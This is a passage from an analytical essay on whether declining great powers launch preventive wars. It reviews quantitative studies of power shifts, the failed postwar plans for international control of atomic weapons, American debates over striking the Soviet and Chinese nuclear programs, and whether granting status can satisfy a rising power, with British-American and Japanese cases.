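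A group at New York University repeated the exercise and found twenty-one cases. *Harvard v NYU*, a comparison of the two lists, excludes rivalries that were mainly dynastic or religious. Among the remaining cases, war followed in twelve of eighteen on the New York list and ten of fourteen on Allison's. The rates are close, but the lists share some rivalries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would be.

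Some of the rivalries also lasted a very long time. The Habsburg-Ottoman case includes wars from 1526 to 1699. If any two hostile great powers had a 1 percent chance of going to war each year, whether or not power was shifting between them, they would have about a 5 percent chance of war over five years and an 82 percent chance over those 173. Part of the difference between Allison's results and MacDonald and Parent's may simply come from the different lengths of time they studied.

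Critics also dispute who was rising. Allison treats the First World War as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany. Levy, in his review for DiCicco and colleagues, objects that the naval race between them was basically over by 1911–12, and that Germany then turned back to the continent, where it feared Russia. Chan argues that in both world wars Germany mainly wanted to dominate Europe and had little interest in replacing Britain as the leading world power. Levy largely agrees, but notes that Britain had always fought to stop any state from dominating Europe, fearing that such a state would then challenge it overseas. William Thompson, whom Levy cites, adds that Allison's list mixes regional struggles with struggles over the whole international system.

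Not all of the twelve wars were preventive. In the 1520s Francis I of France, the ruling power, pushed his allies to invade Habsburg lands to reverse the rise of Charles V, which is close to what Copeland would expect. But a century later the rising power, Sweden, was the attacker. The Habsburg general Wallenstein had planned a Baltic fleet, probably to defend against Sweden. In an early example of containment provoking war, the Swedish king used the plan to argue that he had to strike first.

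One of the four peaceful cases shows that an outside authority can solve the commitment problem. In 1494 Portugal and Spain divided the lands outside Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, after arbitration by the pope. Portugal forced a change to the pope's first proposal, but neither king could lightly defy a man who could excommunicate him. The treaty held even after it became clear that Spain had the better share of the Americas. No outside authority has similar influence over great powers today.

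According to Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, a naive reader of the list would put the chance of war between the United States and China at around 75 percent. The list can't support that estimate because it leaves out the other causes of each war. It does show that many great-power rivalries turned violent before 1945, which is worth remembering when reading MacDonald and Parent.

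### The plan for a quick victory

Like MacDonald and Parent, Lee used numbers to select cases, but found far more war. Lee looked for pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 whose relative output changed by at least 20 percent over about a decade, and kept only those in which the declining state's military planners saw the other as their main enemy in the region. War broke out in ten of the twelve cases. The table sorts the cases by whether the declining state planned to win by maneuver or by attrition.

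| Declining state's plan | Declining state attacked first | Rising state attacked first | No war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maneuver | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Lee gives three reasons why a plan to win by maneuver is so dangerous. It offers a quick victory with few losses. It also works only for a limited time, because a rival that is growing stronger will eventually have enough troops to cover the weak points the plan relies on. Finally, because the plan has to stay secret, the rising state underestimates its opponent and offers too little to keep the peace, which is a specific case of Fearon's argument about hidden information.

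Lee's prediction that a plan of attrition leads to peace failed in five of seven cases. Lee's theory correctly predicted both the outcome and the attacker in seven of the twelve cases, compared with four for Copeland's theory and two for Organski's. But the military plan correctly predicted whether the declining state would attack first in eleven of the twelve cases, all except Austria-Hungary in 1914.

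We should still be careful with this result, because the ten cases of war come from only four conflicts (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars). Organski and Kugler used the same four to argue that the danger comes from the challenger. Also, a government that has already decided to fight may order its generals to find a quick way to win, so the plan could be a result of the decision rather than its cause. Lee replies that in that case Austria would have found a better plan in 1914, but one example does not settle the question.

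Lee's *Power Shifts, Strategy and War* extends the study to fourteen power shifts over two centuries and reaches the same conclusion. It examines Russia's peaceful response to Germany's rise between 1870 and 1890, Germany's war plan of 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

Lee's declining states are also seldom leaders. Japan counts as declining before 1904 because Russia's economy was growing faster, although most histories describe Japan then as a rising power. Britain, the closest thing to a world leader in this period, appears in three of the twelve cases and never attacked first, but it declared war on Germany in 1914 and 1939. Lee reasonably classifies Germany as the attacker because its army moved first, but this classification doesn't show that Britain, a declining leader, twice chose to fight.

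Of the six declining states that struck first, only Japan in 1904 won. France lost to Prussia in 1870, Germany and Austria-Hungary lost the First World War, and Germany and Japan lost the Second.

### How common is preventive war?

The three counts differ so much because they measure different things.

| | What counts as a shift in power | Period | Cases | Followed by war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDonald and Parent | A great power loses a place by share of world output for five years or more | Since 1870 | 18 | 1–4 (6–22%) |
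| Allison | Historians describe a rising power that could displace a ruling one | Since the late 15th century | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Lee | Relative output changes by 20 percent between hostile great powers | 1860–1945 | 12 | 10 (83%) |

MacDonald and Parent include changes of rank between states that had no serious quarrel, which lowers the rate of war they find. Lee deliberately excludes such pairs. Lee's cases are therefore the better comparison for a leader whose main rival is already hostile, but they are misleading for one still deciding whether its rival is an enemy, because they only include states that already had a serious quarrel.

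The studies also count the same war differently. MacDonald and Parent count a war only if it comes close to a change of rank, not decades later. Lee counts the First World War four times, once for each pair of states. Counting pairs makes sense for a theory about two states, but it makes war look more common than it was.

None of these percentages measures how often decline led to preventive war. MacDonald and Parent's range of 6 to 22 percent includes any war near the change of rank, so the rate of preventive war was probably lower. Lee found that the declining state attacked in six of twelve cases, but did not check whether fear of the future was the main motive in each. The political scientist Patrick Rhamey, writing in the same set of reviews as Levy, cites research by Lemke, who found that dominant powers are less likely to strike first than challengers are to attack after overtaking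 them. Lemke and Lee may both be right, since most of Lee's attackers were not dominant powers.

Decline is much more common than major war, so most declining states never start one. Yet all four wars in Lee's study involved an attack by a state that was declining relative to its enemy. A government that considers only how rarely decline leads to war could easily underestimate the danger, because those wars included the two worst in history.

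Zelikow prefers to draw cases from national debates about decline. He thinks this set might be three times as large and would still show plenty of sensible retrenchment. He gives two Chinese examples that fall outside MacDonald and Parent's data. During the Great Leap Forward, China was losing ground to the United States and became more aggressive, breaking with Moscow and attacking India. Within about ten years, under the same leader, the Cultural Revolution had weakened China against the Soviet Union, and it retrenched and sought better relations with Washington.

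MacDonald and Parent recorded military budgets, alliances and disputes, and Lee recorded war plans. Neither they nor Allison recorded whether the leader shared its technology or withheld it. We therefore have a rough idea of how often declining states retrenched, but no comparable estimate of how often they shared or withheld technology, or how well either worked.

### After 1945

Nuclear weapons make it much harder to apply this record to the present. Lee's twelve cases stop in 1945 for that reason. Lee names two later shifts that would otherwise have qualified: the American decline relative to the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1961, and the Soviet decline relative to the United States from 1970 to 1985. Neither led to war between the two countries, although Zelikow notes that the United States considered preventive war between 1949 and 1954.

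Two peaceful cases are weak evidence. If each had carried a 50 percent chance of war, both would still have passed peacefully one time in four. They also involve the same two countries, so they can't show whether nuclear weapons or something else about that rivalry kept the peace. *Harvard v NYU* lists nuclear deterrence, economic interdependence and better information among the things that have changed since 1945. The superpowers traded little with each other, so interdependence is a poor explanation for the peace between them during the Cold War, though it may matter more for the United States and China.

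In 2006, Lee expected a declining America to become aggressive and a rising China to stay cautious, because declining states had so often been the attackers. Lee thought American military strategy would decide whether China could rise peacefully, and cited an argument that China could not then reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack. China has greatly enlarged its nuclear forces since. But on Lee's logic, the leading state would again be tempted to strike if it came to believe it could destroy those forces in one quick, secret attack.

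## Why did the American nuclear monopoly end without a strike or a sharing agreement?

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and they debated sharing and striking. They did neither, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States was losing its lead in one decisive weapon, but its economy stayed far larger than the Soviet Union's. The case is therefore better evidence about the end of a technological lead than about the loss of first place.

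### Stimson's offer

On September 11, 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he suggested offering to stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would lock up its existing bombs, and none of the three countries would use a bomb in war unless all three agreed. They might also exchange what they learned about civilian uses of atomic energy.

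Stimson cared less about whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it would be a willing partner by then. He expected the Soviets to grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb if Americans kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He admitted that an early offer was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring the Soviet bomb a little sooner. Organski's theory implies similar advice, which is to keep the rival satisfied.

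But a hostile Soviet government would also have welcomed Stimson's offer to share, and he had no plan for telling whether the government was hostile. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the idea ill thought-out because it included no safeguards or penalties. Their paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. In July 1945, Stimson had wanted to consider making Soviet political reform a condition of sharing, but by September he thought this demand would only cause resentment.

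The cabinet debated the proposal on September 21. According to the Truman Library's minutes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), six of those present backed Stimson outright, three wanted to keep the secret, and three wanted to postpone a decision. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, asked why the United States should give everything and receive nothing. He recalled how the country had scrapped its navy and then slept until Japan attacked. Stimson answered that there was no secret to give away, because it would come out on its own.

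Some of those present thought Stimson wanted to hand over the bomb itself. Truman told them he was thinking only of scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson that month, made the same point in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He added that the experts had no doubt the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help within four to twenty years.

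James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had begged Stimson not to recommend international talks, according to a State Department record of an October meeting. Byrnes had changed his mind by December, after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage over the Soviets. Stalin then agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. A 1946 paper in the State Department's published records argued that American preeminence would wane, so the United States should lead the effort to control the bomb before anyone else had it. Carr made much the same case for early concessions to Germany.

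### What the United States would share, and when

In January 1946, Byrnes asked a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson to work out a plan. Its consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the former public-power administrator David Lilienthal, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought relying on a treaty banning the bomb was unrealistic and doubted that inspectors alone could enforce one.

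*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still build research laboratories and safer power reactors under license. Because only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, any national bomb plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would be alerted and could take over the plants on theirs.

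*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treated the sharing of knowledge separately from the transfer of facilities. In the first talks, the United States would disclose only the theory that other delegations needed to understand the plan. A committee of project scientists had already sorted American secrets into those to release now, those to release later, and those to keep unless there was effective international control. The talks would require about a third of the second group and none of the third. The proposed international Authority would later receive the information it needed for each task, beginning with raw materials, and weapons research could come last. Governments would negotiate when to transfer the plants and bombs.

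The consultants guessed that the theoretical information might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no significant time. Losing a year would shorten the remaining monopoly by 5 percent if it had twenty years left, and by a quarter if it had four. In return, the United States might get a lasting system of control. The plan also left most of the plants and bombs in American hands during the transition, so if the system collapsed, the United States would still be ahead. This fits Gilpin's account of how technology spreads, because the United States would be trading away something it expected to lose anyway.

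Part of the plan relied on bad science. The consultants hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium so that reactors could use them but bombs could not. They admitted that a country could reverse the process with enough effort, and other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical.

### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but made the terms tougher. In his June 14 speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under his terms, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Baruch argued that there would be little time for debate because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within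 twelve months.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order. All countries would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The United Nations would then organize exchanges of scientific information and supervise compliance.

| Proposal | First step | What happens to American bombs | How to stop cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
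| Stimson | Agreement with Britain and the Soviet Union | The United States locks them up | No method given |
| Acheson-Lilienthal | The Authority takes control of raw materials | The United States gives them up late, on a negotiated schedule | The Authority runs all dangerous work |
| Baruch | The Authority surveys and takes control of raw materials | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | The Authority, inspection, and punishment without a veto |
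| Gromyko | Treaty banning atomic weapons | The United States destroys them within three months | National laws and a committee under the Security Council, with a veto |

### Why the talks failed

Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department, explains that the United States was rapidly demobilizing its army and thought Soviet troops threatened Europe, so it would not give up its bombs without adequate controls. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union replied that it could not negotiate fairly while the Americans had a monopoly they could use to coerce others.

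Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the Soviets had a point. He told Truman that their only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Stalin valued a completed plan at 60 and building his own bomb outside it at 50, and that he would get 0 if he revealed his mines and laboratories and the Americans then backed out. Joining would be his better choice only if he thought the United States was more than 83 percent likely to finish the process. Gromyko's plan would have put the Americans in a similar position. Both sides therefore faced the commitment problem, and dividing the plan into stages could not remove it because one side still had to go first.

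Inspection made a sharing agreement harder to reach. Any system open enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the United States where to bomb Soviet atomic plants. The Soviets had reason to fear this, since some prominent Americans were openly calling for an attack on the plants.

The argument over the veto got more attention than it deserved. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, up to declaring war, regardless of the voting rules. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

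Even a better offer would probably have failed. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash program to build the bomb. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement was possible or even desirable, and thinks they wanted to deny the Americans a political advantage. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted.

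Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. The United States never tried Stimson's direct approach, so we cannot rule out that it would have done better in September 1945. But Stimson proposed it after Stalin had begun his program, and it offered Stalin less security than a bomb of his own.

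### The case for preventive war

Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay were among those who favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the military reasoning, which one general summarized as "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." The military reasoned that because there was no complete defense against bombers, it made sense to destroy them before they took off.

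Civilians also made the case for preventive war. The Department of Defense's *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who expressed its logic. Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, argued that the superpowers would fight sooner or later and that the war would be far worse once both had atomic bombs. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed combining the two options in an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

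The argument depended on how long the monopoly would last. In 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought another country could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and precision industry to build a bomb that quickly. An early American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Many officials were so confident that they opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet tests.

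Soviet secrecy made an American strike less likely because it helped hide how soon the monopoly would end. Hawks who expected the monopoly to last until the mid-1950s saw no need to hurry. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, secrecy can provoke an attack.

The United States was also less able to win such a war than its monopoly suggested. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and had trouble assembling and delivering them. According to minutes at the Truman Library, Truman told his cabinet that he did not know how many bombs there were. Soviet atomic facilities were far apart, and American planners had little idea where to aim. The Soviet army still had about 175 divisions. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet Union occupied Europe for at least a year.

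The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons before 1949, so nuclear deterrence can't explain American restraint until then. But the threat to western Europe had much the same deterrent effect. In the earlier illustration, no shift in power justified a war in which the leader lost 0.6 of the stake in every period. Losing western Europe, the main prize of the Cold War, could easily have been a loss that large.

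### After the monopoly

The Soviet test made the question more urgent. In April 1950, officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. They predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States. They considered preventive war but rejected it.

Nitze's group opposed an unprovoked atomic attack on the Soviet Union partly for military reasons. They thought it would hurt the country badly but probably would not make it surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, and that victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. They did not rule out a preemptive strike, but their main recommendation was a rapid military buildup.

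As late as August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel peace. The administration disowned the speech, and a week later Truman said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

The title of Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* refers to American nuclear superiority, which officials knew would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. Trachtenberg found that this worry went well beyond a few indiscreet generals and affected policy at the highest level. American leaders were cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when they thought their forces were too weak for a general war, but became more willing to risk escalation in Korea once the buildup had taken effect. The United States had about 300 bombs in 1950 and more than 1,000 by 1953, so its ability to strike grew rapidly after it had lost the monopoly.

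In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. President Eisenhower worried about the cost of endless deterrence, but he doubted that victory would be worth having if it left the United States responsible for a ruined Soviet Union. At the end of that year his administration formally rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

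Copeland's theory fits this record fairly well. Having only one rival made an attack more tempting for the United States. But its decline was neither deep nor inevitable in his sense, because its economy was much larger than the Soviet Union's. He would expect it to build up its arms and alliances, as it did.

Organski's theory is also consistent with the absence of war, but it is harder to reconcile with the years senior American officials spent discussing an attack that a satisfied leader should hardly have considered. Gilpin was right that declining leaders are drawn to preventive war, but in this case the attraction was not strong enough to lead to one.

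### China's bomb, 1963–64

The United States faced a similar decision over China in the early 1960s, when it had thousands of nuclear weapons and much better intelligence from satellites. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help stop China's nuclear program or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

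In the spring of 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against a strike on China's nuclear facilities. He expected China's arsenal to be too small to change the balance of power in Asia very much. He also warned that the United States might not find every facility, and that China could rebuild those it lost. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of acting jointly with the Soviet Union, or of acting alone if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

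This case supports Powell's argument that the size of the shift in power matters. In the late 1940s the United States faced a large shift but had little ability to stop it. By 1964 it could have badly damaged the Chinese program, but it had less to fear from a Chinese bomb. Military weakness alone therefore can't explain why the United States did not strike in either case.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

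In 1983 President Reagan announced a program to develop defenses against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could launch a first strike and then use such a shield to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan thought he could calm this fear by sharing the technology, and he repeated his offer to do so at his summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986.

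Reagan proposed that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles over ten years, after which either could deploy defenses. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of the defenses to the laboratory during that time, and the talks broke down over this condition. He did not take Reagan's promise to share the defenses seriously, pointing out that the United States would not even sell his country milking machines.

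The offer had the same weakness as Baruch's, because the Soviet Union would disarm first and receive the technology later, after the president who made the promise had left office. A leader that denies a rival goods in ordinary trade will find it especially hard to convince that rival that it will share its most advanced weapons technology. The case is weaker evidence about declining leaders, however, since the United States was gaining on the Soviet Union in 1986 and did not yet have a working shield to share.

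Fourteen months after Reykjavik, the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev accepted American inspectors at Soviet missile sites, which Stalin would almost certainly have refused. Gorbachev was a very different leader, but he also had less to fear from inspection. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate even after an American first strike, so showing the Americans some of its bases would not let them disarm it.

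## Can a leader grant status instead of capabilities?

The American offers to share atomic science and missile defense would have given the Soviet Union something it could use. A leader that doesn't want to strengthen its rival can offer status accommodation instead. Recognition doesn't slow the rival's growth, so it can help only if the rising state wants rank for its own sake and would give up something else to get it.

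### Why rank might matter

Wohlforth argues in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) that people and governments care about relative position even when it brings them nothing else, whereas economists and realists usually treat rank as a means to safety or wealth. States know where they stand when one is far ahead, but when two are nearly equal, each can claim the higher place, and they quarrel more often about who should defer to whom. Wohlforth therefore expects more conflict as other states catch up with a single superpower, even between states with little material reason to fight.

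Organski also expected trouble near parity, so we can't tell from a count of wars at parity whether rank or the division of benefits caused them. Wohlforth's argument builds on psychology and sociology, and findings about people may not apply to states. Lebow answers in *The Past and Future of War* that states have no feelings, but the people who run them and live in them do, and they feel better about themselves when their country wins.

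Lebow tried to measure how often status motivates war by coding the motives of states that started wars between 1648 and the early 2000s, counting only wars that involved a rising, great or dominant power. He coded 107 motives for 94 wars, since some wars had more than one. Standing, or rank among states, accounts for 62 of the motives (58 percent), security for 18 percent, revenge for 10 percent and material interest for 7 percent. Lebow expects rising states to prove themselves against weak or declining countries and to avoid the dominant power, whose club they want to join. He found only two wars between a rising and a dominant power.

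These figures depend on one scholar's reading of other people's histories. Lebow says he favored the other motives wherever he could, and he coded the First World War under both standing and security. But the article's totals are inconsistent, with 107 states starting 93 wars in one passage and 120 starting 94 in another. The data also include only wars, so they can't show how many states were refused the rank they wanted and stayed at peace, which a leader deciding whether to grant it would need to know.

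Great powers have also tended to grant a rising state recognition after it won a war, which rewards fighting. They did this with Japan after it defeated Russia in 1905. Lebow thinks the link between war and recognition has weakened, since the United States lost standing in world opinion when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

Steven Ward, a political scientist then at Cornell, studied what happens inside a country when its people believe its rise is blocked. *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument of his 2017 book. A rising state may want a larger share of territory, arms or markets, and established powers can often accommodate that. The state becomes much more dangerous when it also rejects international rules and institutions. Ward thinks this happens when people conclude that others will never accept their country as an equal, a belief he calls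 "status immobility." Hardliners then gain influence, and moderate leaders come to agree with them, give in to stay in office, or lose office.

Ward's main cases are Germany before 1914, Germany between the wars, and Japan. The United States in the 1890s is the contrast, because Britain accepted its claims. Kanti Bajpai, one of the reviewers, counted fewer than twenty primary sources in the bibliography, which is little evidence for an argument about how people felt. Ward also begins each case by questioning security motives, then concedes by the end that material motives probably mattered, and cannot say how much weight each deserves.

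Ward's account of Germany shows the difficulty. He argues that Kaiser Wilhelm called his war council of December 1912 because he resented British obstruction, not because of news of Russian strength. Ward may be right, but the Kaiser's resentment that day is weak evidence of why Germany went to war twenty months later.

### Recognition and its limits

In *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations*, a public interview about the book of the same name, Murray (2019) argues that a rising state can't be sure how others see it. It therefore acquires what great powers are known for, such as battleships in 1900 or aircraft carriers today, and alarms its neighbors. Whether this leads to conflict depends on whether the established power recognizes the newcomer as a legitimate great power and accepts the ships, or sees them as evidence of aggression. Murray thinks recognition is easier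 when the two countries see themselves as belonging to one community.

Recognition in this sense includes accepting the rising state's fleet and sphere of influence. This goes well beyond status accommodation, so it offers little support for the idea that a leader can grant a title and withhold everything else.

Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko are more hopeful about what respect can achieve. They use social identity theory, a psychological theory that people want their own groups to compare well with others. A low-ranking group can imitate those above it, compete with them, or look for another field in which to excel. *Prestige Matters*, their 2010 policy brief for the Belfer Center, applies this theory to China and Russia. In the 1990s the United States made entry into leading institutions depend on liberal reforms, and both countries responded by competing. China tested missiles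 in the Taiwan Strait, and Russia tried to build a diplomatic front against the United States. Neither effort worked, so both countries looked for prestige elsewhere. China hosted talks on North Korea's nuclear program and proposed a free trade area with Southeast Asia. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Russia shared intelligence and accepted American bases in Central Asia.

Russia's cooperation did not last. Larson and Shevchenko blame American indifference to its status, citing, among other things, the invasion of Iraq, American support for revolutions in countries neighboring Russia, and an old trade restriction that Congress would not lift. All of these also affected Russian interests. Stopping further NATO enlargement into Russia's neighborhood, as they recommend, would be a military concession as well as a sign of respect.

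China and Russia also behaved differently from each other. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) attributes this to whether each state was rising or declining, which affects the risks a state will take for status. Russia was declining and took more risks. This is close to Copeland's view that a rising state can safely wait, and it suggests that insulting a rising state is less immediately dangerous than insulting a declining one.

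### What Britain gave the United States

Britain's accommodation of the United States between 1895 and 1903 is the usual example of a leader allowing another state to rise peacefully. Britain sometimes granted status and sometimes gave up real interests, and it helps to distinguish the two.

The first grant was purely ceremonial. Adams (2002), in *Our Brothers Across the Ocean?*, a history of British policy toward the United States, notes that by 1893 Britain had raised its legation in Washington to an embassy, a rank then mostly reserved for great powers. The ambassador thought this marked a new epoch of good will. Two years later the countries were close to a war scare, so the gesture alone had achieved little.

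The quarrel was over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. In July 1895, Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain accept arbitration. He wrote in *The Olney Corollary* that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent." The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, took more than four months to reply. According to The Spectator of December 21, he answered that the Monroe Doctrine, the American rule against European interference in the Americas, was no part of international law. President Grover Cleveland then sent Congress a message that hinted at war, and Salisbury agreed to arbitration. The New Zealand Herald of February 4, 1896, reported that Salisbury had "strongly supported the original Monroe doctrine."

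Salisbury had given way on status, because accepting arbitration implied that the United States could have a say in a dispute between Britain and a third country. But he gave up very little land. The arbitration treaty protected territory that either side had held for fifty years, and in 1899 the tribunal awarded most of the disputed area to British Guiana.

Britain conceded more in the later settlements. An 1850 treaty had barred both Britain and the United States from taking exclusive control of a canal across Central America. Its replacement gave the United States the exclusive right to regulate and manage one (FCDO, 1902). An American canal would let the US Navy move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. In 1903, a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and an English judge settled the border between Alaska and Canada. The English judge voted with the Americans, and Canada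 lost its claim to harbors on that coast.

| Issue | Status granted | Material interest conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy, 1893 | Diplomatic rank of a great power | None |
| Venezuela, 1895–99 | A say in disputes throughout the Americas | A little land |
| Canal, 1901 | Acceptance as the leading power in the region | An equal share in controlling a future canal |
| Alaska, 1903 | Little | Canada's claim to ports on the coast |

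Status alone did not satisfy the United States, which still wanted the canal and the Alaskan coastline after Britain had accepted its special position. President Theodore Roosevelt had made it known that he would draw the Alaskan boundary himself if the tribunal failed. The Venezuela dispute is the best evidence that a leader can concede status without conceding capabilities.

Even there, the American motive is open to doubt. Olney listed the dangers of letting European powers expand in South America, and put the loss of prestige "among the least of them." He worried more about hostile bases nearby and the cost of a large standing army. He may have played down pride to strengthen his legal case, but we can't assume that the United States wanted recognition most.

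### Friendship or weakness?

Murray argues that British and American leaders changed the nature of their disputes during the Venezuelan crisis by appealing to a common "Anglo-Saxon" identity. Arthur Balfour, a future prime minister, said in January 1896 that a war with the United States would have some of the "unnatural horror of a civil war." Murray says that once each side thought of the other as family, they could bargain over questions that had seemed impossible to compromise on. Britain never saw Germany this way, although the United States was seizing far more territory than Germany was.

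The historian Campbell, in *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903*, gives a simpler explanation. The United States won complete diplomatic victories in the disputes over Venezuela, the canal and Alaska because it had more power in the region and a better strategic position. Olney said so at the time. Britain was short of allies and fighting a long war in South Africa, while Germany was building a fleet across the North Sea. Anne Clunan, another of Ward's reviewers, wonders whether Britain cared less about American growth mainly because its chief concern was the European balance of power.

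Adams's account of Lord Lansdowne, foreign secretary from 1900 to 1905, mostly supports Campbell. Lansdowne judged the strength of American feeling in each dispute before choosing a policy. When tension became serious, he conceded interests that were not vital. Otherwise, he relied on declarations of friendship and of support for the Monroe Doctrine. Britain also gained materially, because it could abandon its defenses in the Western Hemisphere and send the forces elsewhere.

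Murray has a partial reply, which is that sentiment affects what a government can concede. Campbell notes that the American victories caused little resentment in Britain. The same concessions to Germany would have been much harder to defend in Parliament. Anglo-Saxonism was also popular on both sides of the Atlantic, so politicians had not just invented it to excuse a retreat. Britain seems to have made concessions because it was weak, and the language of kinship let it do so without an uproar at home.

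The friendship also rested partly on a mistaken American belief that Britain had blocked European intervention in the 1898 war with Spain and had stood up to Germany at Manila. Adams says Britain did neither, although it did let the Americans use its ports and its telegraph cable at Hong Kong. Despite this goodwill, the two governments settled little else after the Alaskan decision and failed to agree on a joint policy in the Far East.

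### What Japan was refused

At the Paris peace conference in 1919, the victors treated Japan as one of the five principal powers and gave it a permanent seat on the council of the new League of Nations. Japan also asked them to write racial equality into the League's covenant. Its final proposal merely endorsed the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. Eleven of the seventeen delegates present voted for it, but President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous. Australia had fought the proposal because it feared for its ban on Asian immigration, and Britain would not overrule Australia.

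Japan still kept Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shandong and gained control of German islands in the north Pacific. Wilson gave way on Shandong partly because he feared that Japan, already refused a statement of equality, would stay out of the League. The Western powers in Paris thus conceded land when the statement would have been a much smaller concession. Britain had done the reverse in Venezuela, where it conceded status and kept the land.

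The naval treaty of 1922 left Japan with a visibly lower rank. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of large warships, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japanese negotiators had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. But Japan could concentrate its fleet in the western Pacific. If the United States had kept half its tonnage in the Atlantic, it would have had 262,500 tons in the Pacific, less than Japan. The Americans and British also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands there. Japan would have lost an unlimited naval arms race, because the American economy was several times larger.

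The treaty was good for Japan's security but bad for its pride, so Japan's response helps show how much each mattered. Japan signed despite the insult of 1919, which suggests that the insult was not decisive, but its later withdrawal suggests that it cared about more than security. *The Delusion of Peak China* cites Japan's acceptance of the treaty's limits as evidence that rising powers often cooperate, and argues that they do so more readily when an order is open to newcomers and its procedures are fair.

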